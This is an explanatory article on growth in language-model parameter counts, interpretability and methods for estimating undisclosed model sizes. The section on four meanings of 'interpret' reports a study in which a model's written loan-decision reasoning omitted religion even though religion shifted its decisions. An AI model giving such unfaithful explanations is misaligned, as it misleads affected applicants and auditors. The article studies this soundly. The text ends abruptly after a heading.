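# Growth in the parameter counts of large language models, and why larger models are harder to interpret

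## Parameters, and what it means to interpret a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its output depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, and the size of a model usually means how many parameters it has. Models had about a hundred million parameters in 2018, and the largest had trillions by 2026. A common claim is that larger models are harder to interpret, which would mean that people understand the most capable systems least. Whether this is true depends partly on how size is measured, and much more on what counts as interpreting a model.

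### From text to numbers and back

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Its basic unit, a neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products and adds a number called the bias. Take a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the result is 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. If they are 1 and 1, the result is −0.3, which many networks replace with zero. The two weights and the bias are parameters, and they stay the same for every input. The network computes the results, 0.7 and 0, from the inputs, and these are called activations.

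Developers set a model's parameters through training, not by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how they start with random values and train the model only to predict the next word in a huge body of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Training ends after trillions of attempts, and the parameters then stay fixed.

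The model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a model might split into "un" and "happiness", and puts the usual vocabulary at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model stores a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The length of a row is the model's width. To read a token, the model looks up its row, and the rest of the computation is a series of changes to those numbers.

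A stack of layers makes the changes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers each have two parts. The first part, attention, carries information from one token to another. It computes a "query" for each token, compares it with a "key" for every earlier token, and blends in "values" from the tokens whose keys match best. The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. It expands the token's row to roughly four times its width, applies a simple function, and shrinks it back to its original width. After the last layer, the model turns the final row into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the text so far is "Paris is the capital of", the score for "France" should be high.

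No single parameter holds a fact about Paris. Clubic's *Un paramètre d'IA, qu'est-ce que c'est* explains that one piece of knowledge draws on a great many parameters, and that one parameter takes part in many unrelated calculations. Learning that a particular parameter equals −0.42 therefore tells you almost nothing. Anyone who has the parameters can read them all and record every activation, which Quanta Magazine compares to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each neuron, but those numbers alone don't explain how the model works.

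### Counting the parameters

In a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the count follows from the shape. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the standard approximation:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width², plus the vocabulary table

*Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) shows where the 12 comes from. Attention needs four width × width grids of numbers, three to compute the queries, keys and values and a fourth to produce the output, which comes to 4 × width². The feed-forward part needs one grid that expands from the width to four times the width and another that reverses the expansion. These add 8 × width², for a total of 12 × width².

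GPT-3, the model OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The width squared is about 151 million, and each layer has about 12 times that many parameters, or 1.81 billion, so the 96 layers together have 173.9 billion. The vocabulary table, which covers 50,257 tokens, adds 0.62 billion, and a table that marks each token's position in the text adds 0.03 billion. The total is 174.6 billion, which matches the count in the paper's appendix and is usually rounded to 175 billion.

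Later designs depart from these proportions, so the rule is less reliable for them. With the layers and widths that Roitman lists, it gives 406 billion parameters for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which is nearly exact, but 159 billion for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion. The rule gives the right order of magnitude and often the right first digit.

Whether to count the vocabulary table is a matter of convention. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because their fitted curves came out cleaner without it. The later Chinchilla study of the same question included it, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) had to convert between the two counts before comparing their results. For GPT-3, the choice changes the total by less than half a percent. In the smallest model in the GPT-3 family, with 12 layers and a width of 768, the layers hold 85 million parameters and the tables another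 40 million, so the total is either 85 million or 125 million depending on the convention. The choice therefore matters in comparisons that include very small models.

### Total and active parameters

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) points out that the number of parameters such a model uses on one token (its active parameters) therefore differs from the number it stores (its total parameters), whereas the two are equal in a dense model.

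A small example is gpt-oss-20b, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that each layer has 32 experts and that each token passes through four of them. The experts hold 19.12 billion of the model's 20.91 billion parameters, and each token uses one eighth of those, or 2.39 billion. Attention adds 0.64 billion and the table that produces the final scores adds 0.58 billion, for a total of 3.61 billion active parameters. The model therefore takes about as much storage as a dense model with 21 billion parameters, but about as much computation to run as one with 3.6 billion.

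Active parameter counts also depend on whether they include the input table, from which the model looks up only one row per token. OpenAI leaves this table out but includes the output table. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a model with 31.7 billion total parameters has 3.31 billion active parameters without the input table and 3.75 billion with it, a 13% difference.

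### Compute, memory and capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). To a good approximation,

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, the product is 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in attention, which the GPT-3 paper puts at typically less than a tenth of the total for models of that kind. That share rises as the texts get longer.

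For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should use the number of active parameters, not the total. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and using the total parameter count would make the estimate 31 times too high.

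Memory depends on the total, because the router may call on any expert for the next token and so all of them have to be at hand:

memory ≈ total parameters × bytes per parameter

At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, GPT-3 would fill about 350 gigabytes. Developers can shrink a model's file without changing its parameter count by storing each parameter less precisely. OpenAI stores the experts of gpt-oss-20b at 4.25 bits per parameter, a little over half a byte, so the experts take 10.2 gigabytes. If the remaining 1.8 billion parameters take two bytes each, they add another 3.6 gigabytes. The file OpenAI released is 13.7 gigabytes, compared with 42 gigabytes if every parameter took two bytes.

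Capability, meaning how well a model does at tasks, is distinct from all of these quantities. It usually rises with them, since a developer with a larger budget tends to build a larger model and train it for longer, and the results tend to improve (the fitted formulas for this, called scaling laws, come later). But they don't always rise together. The GPT-3 paper lists 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute for RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters, and 4.8 × 10²¹ for a GPT-3 variant seven times its size. The two figures are close because RoBERTa-Large was trained on more text.

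Parameter count is even more loosely related to capability. gpt-oss-120b has nearly six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, yet on a 2025 mathematics competition, with software tools allowed, the smaller model scored 98.7% and the larger 97.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the smaller model scored 71.5% without tools and the larger 80.1%. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge-heavy tests to its size. Tom's Hardware's *A primer on key AI LLM concepts* compares parameter count to a processor's clock speed, in that bigger is usually but not automatically better. This complicates the claim that larger models are harder to interpret. A large recent model differs from a small old one in size, training and capability, so if it turns out to be harder to understand, any of the three could be the reason.

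### Four meanings of "interpret"

Interpretability is a vaguer concept than parameter count. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that papers routinely called models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that the concept was still ill-defined and often treated as a single property.

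Lipton's strictest criterion for interpretability is that a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. GPT-3 uses about 350 billion operations to produce one token, so a person doing one operation per second without a break would need 11,000 years. The smallest model in the family would take eight years per token. Lipton also observed that a model's size and the work behind one answer can grow at different rates, as in a decision tree, where each case follows a single branch. Mixture-of-experts models also use only some of their parameters for each token, but a token from gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters, would still take well over two centuries. No language model meets this criterion, so it is of little use in explaining why larger ones are harder to interpret.

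Four weaker meanings leave room for models to differ.

1. Explaining one answer: why did the model give this output for this input?
2. Describing a mechanism: which parts of the network produce a behaviour, and by what steps?
3. Predicting behaviour: can a person foresee what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried? *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested something close to this on short formulas, by asking people multiple-choice questions about the output.
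4. Auditing: does the model meet a stated standard, in the judgement of someone other than the team that built it?

A model's written reasoning can omit a factor that affected its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on synthetic applications. They produced pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion, and compared the models' decisions and chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In one pair with different religions but identical finances, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application and approved the other. When it refused, it described the applicant's ratio of debt to income as a decisive problem; when it approved, it wrote that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It didn't mention religion in either case. Across 2,500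 pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision changed, it cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of its responses.

A refused applicant who wants to know why can read in the written reasoning that the debt is too high, then pay some of it off and apply again. But the reasoning may lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the decision. Lipton raised this worry about the "right to explanation" in European Union rules, asking how anyone could show that an explanation was correct and not merely appeasing.

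A regulator whose standard is "religion must not affect the decision" can establish that the model fails without reading its reasoning or examining the network. The evidence is that, across all the pairs, more decisions flipped in favour of one group than the other. This imbalance describes the model's treatment of 2,500 applications together, and doesn't show whether religion changed the decision for a particular applicant. The model answered each version of an application only once, and a trivial change of wording can flip a borderline decision, so any single flipped pair may be due to chance.

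Prediction is distinct from both. A loan broker who had watched the model for a month might guess most of its decisions from the debt ratio alone, and in that sense know it well, without noticing a net shift of under four points. Nobody in this example has identified a mechanism, either. Arcuschin and colleagues say that untangling the causal pathway would take more than their method, which examines only the model's inputs and outputs. As an audit, the method is also limited to attributes that another language model proposed, so a clean result would not rule out the influence of any others.

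Conversely, a very small model can be fully understood and still fail an audit. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of factors like debt ratio and late payments, and Lipton notes that it cites interpretability as a motive. Anyone with the formula can describe the whole mechanism, explain a score and predict the next one with a pocket calculator. Such a formula could fail an audit for racial discrimination if one of its factors tracked race closely enough. The weights would not reveal this, so an auditor would have to compare outcomes across groups, as with a language model.

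So there is no reason to expect size to affect all four in the same way. A description of a larger model's mechanism has to cover more components. A test with 2,500 pairs of loan applications doesn't need more pairs for a larger model, though each answer may take more computation.

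## How model sizes have changed since 2012

Language models grew slowly until 2018 and very fast from then until 2020. The leading models grew more slowly until 2023, shrank in 2024 and have grown again since, at least among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This sequence is fairly clear, but published growth rates range from 5% a year to eightfold a year, mostly because researchers chose different models and starting years.

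### Slow growth before 2018

Most figures for this period come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models. Three researchers compiled the sizes of 139 systems built between 1952 and 2021 for Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. They found no jump in size around 2012 in any field, even though deep neural networks spread through image recognition and language processing between about 2011 and 2013. They took the lack of a jump as weak evidence that neural networks had caught up with older methods gradually. Judging by eye, they estimated that sizes had doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until somewhere between 2016 and 2018.

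*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) uses a larger set of 238 systems. Each system had more than 1,000 citations, was widely accepted as historically important, set a new best result on a relevant test, or had a role in an important product such as a popular search engine. The team recorded only the largest model from each paper. When a paper gave no parameter count, they could usually calculate it from the model's design, as one can for GPT-3 from the number and width of its layers.

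Up to 2018, model sizes grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), doubling about every 40 months. This rate comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of size over time.

Between 2012 and 2018, models would have become 3.5 times as large under the slower estimate (doubling every 40 months) and 8 to 16 times as large under the faster one (doubling every 18 to 24 months). The faster estimate is rougher, but it is probably more accurate for this period because it starts in 2000, while the slower one starts in 1952 and includes the early decades of slow growth.

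### The rise from 2018 to 2022

OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, according to Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024). That is a 1,500-fold increase in two years, or about 39-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues found that notable systems as a whole grew about eightfold a year (0.9 orders of magnitude) from 2018 to 2022, which was slower than the GPT models but still far faster than before 2018. Language models led the rise. Vision models grew at a steadier and more moderate pace, and the growth of game-playing systems slowed.

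The team published two different totals for the growth in language model size over these four years. Their paper gives five orders of magnitude, and a summary post with the same title (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gives four. They don't explain the difference, but both figures can be derived from a table of results that is nearly the same in both texts. The table lists 30 million parameters at the start of the period and 2 trillion at the end, a ratio of about 67,000, or 4.8 orders of magnitude, which rounds to five. The fitted line rises by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.6 over four years, which rounds to four. So the higher figure probably compares the two end points, and the lower one follows the trend. The trend is the safer measure, since a single huge model at the end can greatly change the ratio of end points.

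Of the 129 systems from these years, 102 had at most about 20 billion parameters, and their sizes doubled every eight months, or roughly tripled each year. The other 27 had about 70 billion or more and showed no growth. A single trend line through all 129 rises faster than either group, at eightfold a year, because the very large models appeared only from 2020 onwards and raised its later end. Villalobos and colleagues thought that two trends might explain the data better than one, but they warned that splitting so few systems by both date and size risks mistaking noise for a pattern.

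### The parameter gap

Very few notable models of the time had between 20 and 70 billion parameters, a scarcity that Villalobos and colleagues called the parameter gap. To test whether chance could explain it, they simulated 10,000 datasets in which model size followed a steady trend plus random noise. They estimated the probability of a gap this wide at about 1 in 100,000, which is too small for 10,000 simulations to measure directly. When they repeated the simulation with language models alone, the probability was 2%. This figure is more useful because nearly all the models above the gap were language models, and it still makes chance an unlikely explanation.

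The dataset's rules explain some of the missing models. Anthropic had built a 52-billion-parameter model, but it met none of the criteria. Google's PaLM had a 62-billion-parameter version and HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, had a 39-billion one, but the team counted only the largest model in each paper. It is still odd that so few teams chose a model in this range as their largest.

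One explanation is that training a model across several computing nodes takes a lot more engineering than training it on one. A node is a unit of 8 or 16 closely connected GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), and a single node can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. A team that has done the extra work to go beyond that might as well build something much larger. But the practitioners the researchers contacted did not name this threshold as a major factor in their decisions.

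The researchers found more support for an explanation based on competition. GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier language model. Teams that wanted to beat it at generating text mostly built models of similar size or larger, while teams with other aims, such as working in Arabic or Japanese, kept their models small. This explanation also has a weakness, because Word2Vec, an earlier language system, was about ten times as large as its predecessors too, and no gap in model sizes followed.

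Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and developers have since filled it. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 94 open-weight mixture-of-experts models from December 2024 to December 2026, 18 of which have between 20 and 70 billion total parameters.

### The reversal of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without stating its size. Erdil puts it at 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, which implies that parameter counts grew about 2.3-fold a year between the two models. Erdil estimated that at this rate the leading models would have been approaching 10 trillion parameters by December 2024. Instead, Erdil put OpenAI's GPT-4o at about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion, and concluded that leading models had shrunk by close to an order of magnitude. On these figures, that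 conclusion fits GPT-4o, which is a ninth of GPT-4's size, much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is between a fifth and a quarter of it.

Erdil inferred the sizes of the closed models from their prices and speeds, a method the next section explains. He warned that the figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. Even at 400 billion parameters, GPT-4o would be less than a quarter of GPT-4's size.

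Open-weight models provide firmer evidence. At the end of 2024, the two that ranked highest on an index combining many test scores were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both did better overall than the original GPT-4. If the unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is even roughly right, developers could match it with less than a tenth as many.

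Erdil attributed the reversal partly to the cost of serving models to many more users, and did not expect it to last. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Outsiders can't check these forecasts for closed models, because their developers no longer publish sizes. Among the open-weight models that Raschka lists, none passed 1.8 trillion parameters until July 2026.

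### Growth among open-weight models since 2024

The developers of open-weight models do publish their counts, which show a clear return to growth. The table starts with GPT-3 for comparison, then lists DeepSeek V3 and some of the largest open-weight releases up to 1 December 2026. The figures come mainly from Raschka. The technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K3* (2026), and Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), give the same counts for the models they cover. Raschka's list omits the 2.4-trillion-parameter model from Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, so the figures for that model come from Qwen's description.

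| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | mid-2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
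| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% |
| LongCat-2.5 | Meituan | November 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 3.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% |

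Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has set most of the recent size records. It said in its launch announcement for Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Kimi K3 has 896 experts and sends each token through 16 of them. Developers made two later models in Raschka's list, one of them Kimi K3.1 Pro, by training Kimi K3 further, so both have the same 2.8 trillion parameters as Kimi K3. The largest size in the list therefore did not change between July and December 2026.

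Kimi K3 came out a little over six years after GPT-3 and has 16 times as many total parameters, which is growth of about 1.6-fold a year. Active parameters, the ones used to process each token, fell by 41%, from 175 billion to 104 billion. For interpretability, this means that tracing a single token through Kimi K3 involves fewer parameters than in GPT-3, but describing everything the network can do requires accounting for 16 times as many.

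The number of active parameters (those used per token) fell because of the switch from a dense model to mixture-of-experts models, and has risen since. In the 19 months from DeepSeek V3 to Kimi K3, active parameters rose 2.8-fold and total parameters 4.2-fold. Kimi K3 still has only about a quarter as many active parameters as Llama-3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024.

Training compute has risen even where active parameters have fallen. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the main training run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Pro has 28% as many active parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on 110 times as many tokens, so that run took 31 times as much compute.

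For some recent models, the total depends on how parameters are counted. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives 552 billion parameters for the main network of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but the model also has lookup tables with another 196 billion, which raise the total by 36%. It uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes an answer. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for each token. It uses 3.4 billion different parameters, or 5.4 billion if every use is counted.

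### How the choice of models changes the growth rate

Two further sources use very different samples. *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports an analysis by the market research firm Omdia, which found that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown by about 5% a year since 2021, after rising more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studies downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The table compares their results with the earlier ones, all converted to growth per year.

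| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable systems, single trend line | 2018–2022 | 8-fold |
| Notable systems below the parameter gap | 2018–2022 | 3-fold |
| Notable systems above the parameter gap | 2018–2022 | none |
| GPT-3 to Kimi K3, total parameters | 2020–2026 | 1.6-fold |
| DeepSeek V3 to Kimi K3, total parameters | 2024–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Frontier models, according to Omdia | 2021–2026 | 1.05-fold |
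| Downloaded open models, mean size | 2023–2025 | 5-fold |
| Downloaded open models, median size | 2023–2025 | 1.1-fold |

The growth rate of the largest models of their time depends heavily on the starting date. Omdia's 5% is far below the 1.6-fold rate from GPT-3 to Kimi K3, but it starts only a year later. During that year developers built the first mixture-of-experts models with over a trillion parameters, and the dataset of Villalobos and colleagues reaches about 2 trillion by 2022. Growth from there to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion is 1.4-fold in four or five years, or about 8% a year, which is close to Omdia's figure even though Omdia published before Kimi K3 came out. The record is older still if other kinds of model count. In 2021 Epoch AI had already found a Facebook recommender system, which picks items to show to users, with 12 trillion parameters, over four times as many as Kimi K3.

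Samples of notable models are less sensitive to single cases, but they depend on the definition of "notable". Epoch, whose database now covers over 3,700 models, has changed its definition. Under the current criteria, listed in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a model now also qualifies if it has over a million monthly users or cost more than a million dollars to train. The cost rule admits expensive models, which tend to be large, even if no one cites them. A trend line fitted under the new rules would therefore not be strictly comparable with the one from 2022.

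Missing data can distort the trend as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that reported parameter counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while the leading laboratories stopped reporting theirs. The plateau may therefore owe as much to missing figures as to the actual sizes of new models. Estimates can fill the gaps, but they have wide margins of error. Epoch grades its entries by confidence, and the middle grade, "likely", means the true value is probably within a factor of ten either way. An error of that size would be as large as the whole reversal Erdil described.

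Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose about 25-fold, from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, which is slightly larger than RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019. A few downloads of very large models can raise the mean substantially while barely changing the median. The sample includes image and audio models as well as language models.

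Growth rates for training compute vary much less between samples than those for parameter counts. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4-fold a year for notable models since 2010, and its *Trends in AI* gives 5-fold a year for frontier language models. Parameter counts have no comparably steady rate, so a growth rate for model size means little without the sample and dates it covers. The claim that people understand the most capable systems least is about the leading models, and most of their sizes are now undisclosed.

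## How the size of an undisclosed model is estimated

According to The Decoder, GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model without a disclosed parameter count. Other leading laboratories also stopped publishing sizes, and Thompson (2026), who maintains a table of figures on more than 800 language models, writes that they have generally kept their designs and training details confidential since about 2023. Outsiders can still observe a model's speed, price and recall of facts. Speed and price mostly reflect the number of active parameters, while recall of obscure facts is a better guide to the total number.

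### Price and speed

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read every parameter they use from memory. If a group of chips can read 20 terabytes a second, a dense model with 200 billion parameters, at one byte each, can write at most 100 tokens a second for a single user, because reading its 200 gigabytes takes a hundredth of a second. DeepSeek V4-Pro has eight times as many parameters, but speed alone would make it look smaller. It uses only 49 billion parameters per token, so on the same chips, also at one byte each, its limit would be about 400 tokens a second.

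In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second per user and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. These figures suggest that GPT-4o was smaller, but they don't show by how much. To estimate its size, Erdil used a model of serving costs that valued an hour on an H200, an Nvidia chip, at $3. At $10 per million tokens, a chip has to produce 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second, to cover that cost (ignoring what OpenAI charges for input). Eight chips have to produce 667 a second. If each user gets 100, the chips must serve at least seven users at once.

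Processing many users' requests together is called batching. The chips read each parameter once and apply it to every user's token, so a larger batch makes each token cheaper but makes every user wait longer for it. A model of a given size therefore has a curve of possible speeds and prices. Erdil calculated these curves for GPT-4 and for hypothetical scaled-down versions of it, and judged that only a much smaller model could comfortably exceed 100 tokens a second. Allowing for some profit, he estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. An eighth of the unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which he gave as around 200 billion. His margin was a factor of two, so the range is 100 to 400 billion.

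Several inputs to the estimate are guesses. Outsiders don't know the batch size, which matters especially for mixture-of-experts models. The tokens in a large batch go to different experts, so the chips may have to read most of the model at every step, and speed then depends partly on the total parameter count, as well as on the number used for each token. The number format matters too, because chips can read twice as many parameters in the same time if each takes half a byte instead of one.

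Profit margins may be the largest unknown. If serving cost rises in proportion to size, a company that spends $5 to produce $10 worth of tokens is running a model twice as large as a company that spends $2.50 to produce the same tokens. Thompson notes that some laboratories charge close to cost while others add substantial profit. Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 60 tokens a second for $15 per million tokens, and Erdil thought a very well optimised system might break even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. His estimate of 400 billion parameters for Sonnet therefore depends heavily on the assumption that Anthropic charges well above cost. Pricing rules also differ between companies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 requests of more than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same price per token at any length.

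The GPT-4o estimate also assumes that the model has the same share of parameters active as GPT-4, because Erdil based it on hypothetical scaled-down copies of GPT-4. If GPT-4o uses a smaller share per token, its total could be well above 200 billion at the same speed and price.

Another method combines timing with the probabilities that some services return alongside each token. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* to estimate the parameter counts of open-weight models above 3 billion parameters, with an average error of about 53%.

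### Obscure facts

A model can calculate a sum, but it has to store a fact such as the year a small town was founded. Even if the model can narrow the year down to 500 candidates, picking the right one takes about 9 bits of information. Experiments suggest that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so each such fact takes up a few parameters, and the number of facts a model knows sets a minimum for its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026) turned this idea into a test. Li is chief scientist of Pine AI, a start-up that makes an AI assistant.

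The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. One question in the first tier asks for the capital of Norway, one in the fifth asks when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and one in the seventh asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. Li sorted the questions with six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. He put each question in the tier of the smallest reference model that could answer it, and the questions that none of them could answer in the seventh tier.

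In the April version, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer cost a point. A model's score was the average of its seven tier averages. Li fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models:

score ≈ 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points to the score. Solving the formula for size gives an estimate for a closed model. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, and (0.719 − 0.132) / 0.147 is 3.99, which gives 10^3.99 billion, or about 9.8 trillion, parameters. Li's figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, was 9.7 trillion, with a 90% prediction interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion. That interval should contain the true size nine times out of ten, provided closed models scatter around the line as open ones do.

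Using the line to estimate a model's size from its score magnifies small errors. One extra point on the score raises the estimate by 17%, and five extra points more than double it. The largest model used to fit the line had 1.6 trillion parameters. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is six times that, so Li could not check whether the line holds at that size.

### The replication and the revised estimate

In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), published on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two problems that mattered. The first was that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, although Li had written that a tier's score could fall below zero if a model gave enough wrong answers. This floor mostly helped small models, which tend to guess when they don't know. With the floor, models under a billion parameters scored about 0.05 and those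 above 500 billion about 0.57. Without it, the small models fell to −0.39 and the large ones only to 0.51. Removing the floor therefore spread the same range of sizes over a much wider range of scores, so each extra point implied a smaller increase in size, and the estimates for the top models shrank.

The second problem was ambiguous questions. About a quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name that several researchers shared. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in. The expected answer was "Greenland", but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. When Benjamin and Lawrence removed 131 questions along with the floor, their estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They took the drop as evidence that the method depends too much on choices like these, and did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the model's true size.

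Removing the floor isn't clearly an improvement. It made the line fit the known models less well. R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, fell from 0.917 to 0.815. But a good fit among known models doesn't establish which line to extend beyond them. The original interval for GPT-5.5 started at 3.2 trillion parameters, so it excluded the new estimate. That interval accounted for scatter around one line, but not for the possibility that another reasonable scoring method would produce a different line.

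Li accepted the criticisms in a reply under the post and said that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days. Li then varied the penalty for wrong answers, the floor and the set of open models, and got estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

Li has since revised the paper. The new version drops the penalty, so a score is the share of questions answered correctly, with half credit for some partial answers, and the floor no longer matters. It uses 1,311 questions and 93 open-weight models.

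| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Scoring | Total parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, April 2026 | Penalty, with floor | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion |
| Replication | Penalty, no floor, 131 questions removed | 1.5 trillion | 0.26–8.3 trillion |
| Revised paper | No penalty, 89 questions removed | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

To test the revised line, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models, but some errors were much larger. The method estimated a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia at about 490 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

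Refusals can also distort the estimates. If wrong answers aren't penalised, a refusal gets the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that often refuses looks small. The revised line puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters without extended reasoning, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models. A heavy penalty for wrong answers raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 to 1.5 trillion, but lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. Li recommends treating the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

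### What the test shows about size and recall

Two findings about open-weight models survived the replication, and they rest on published sizes.

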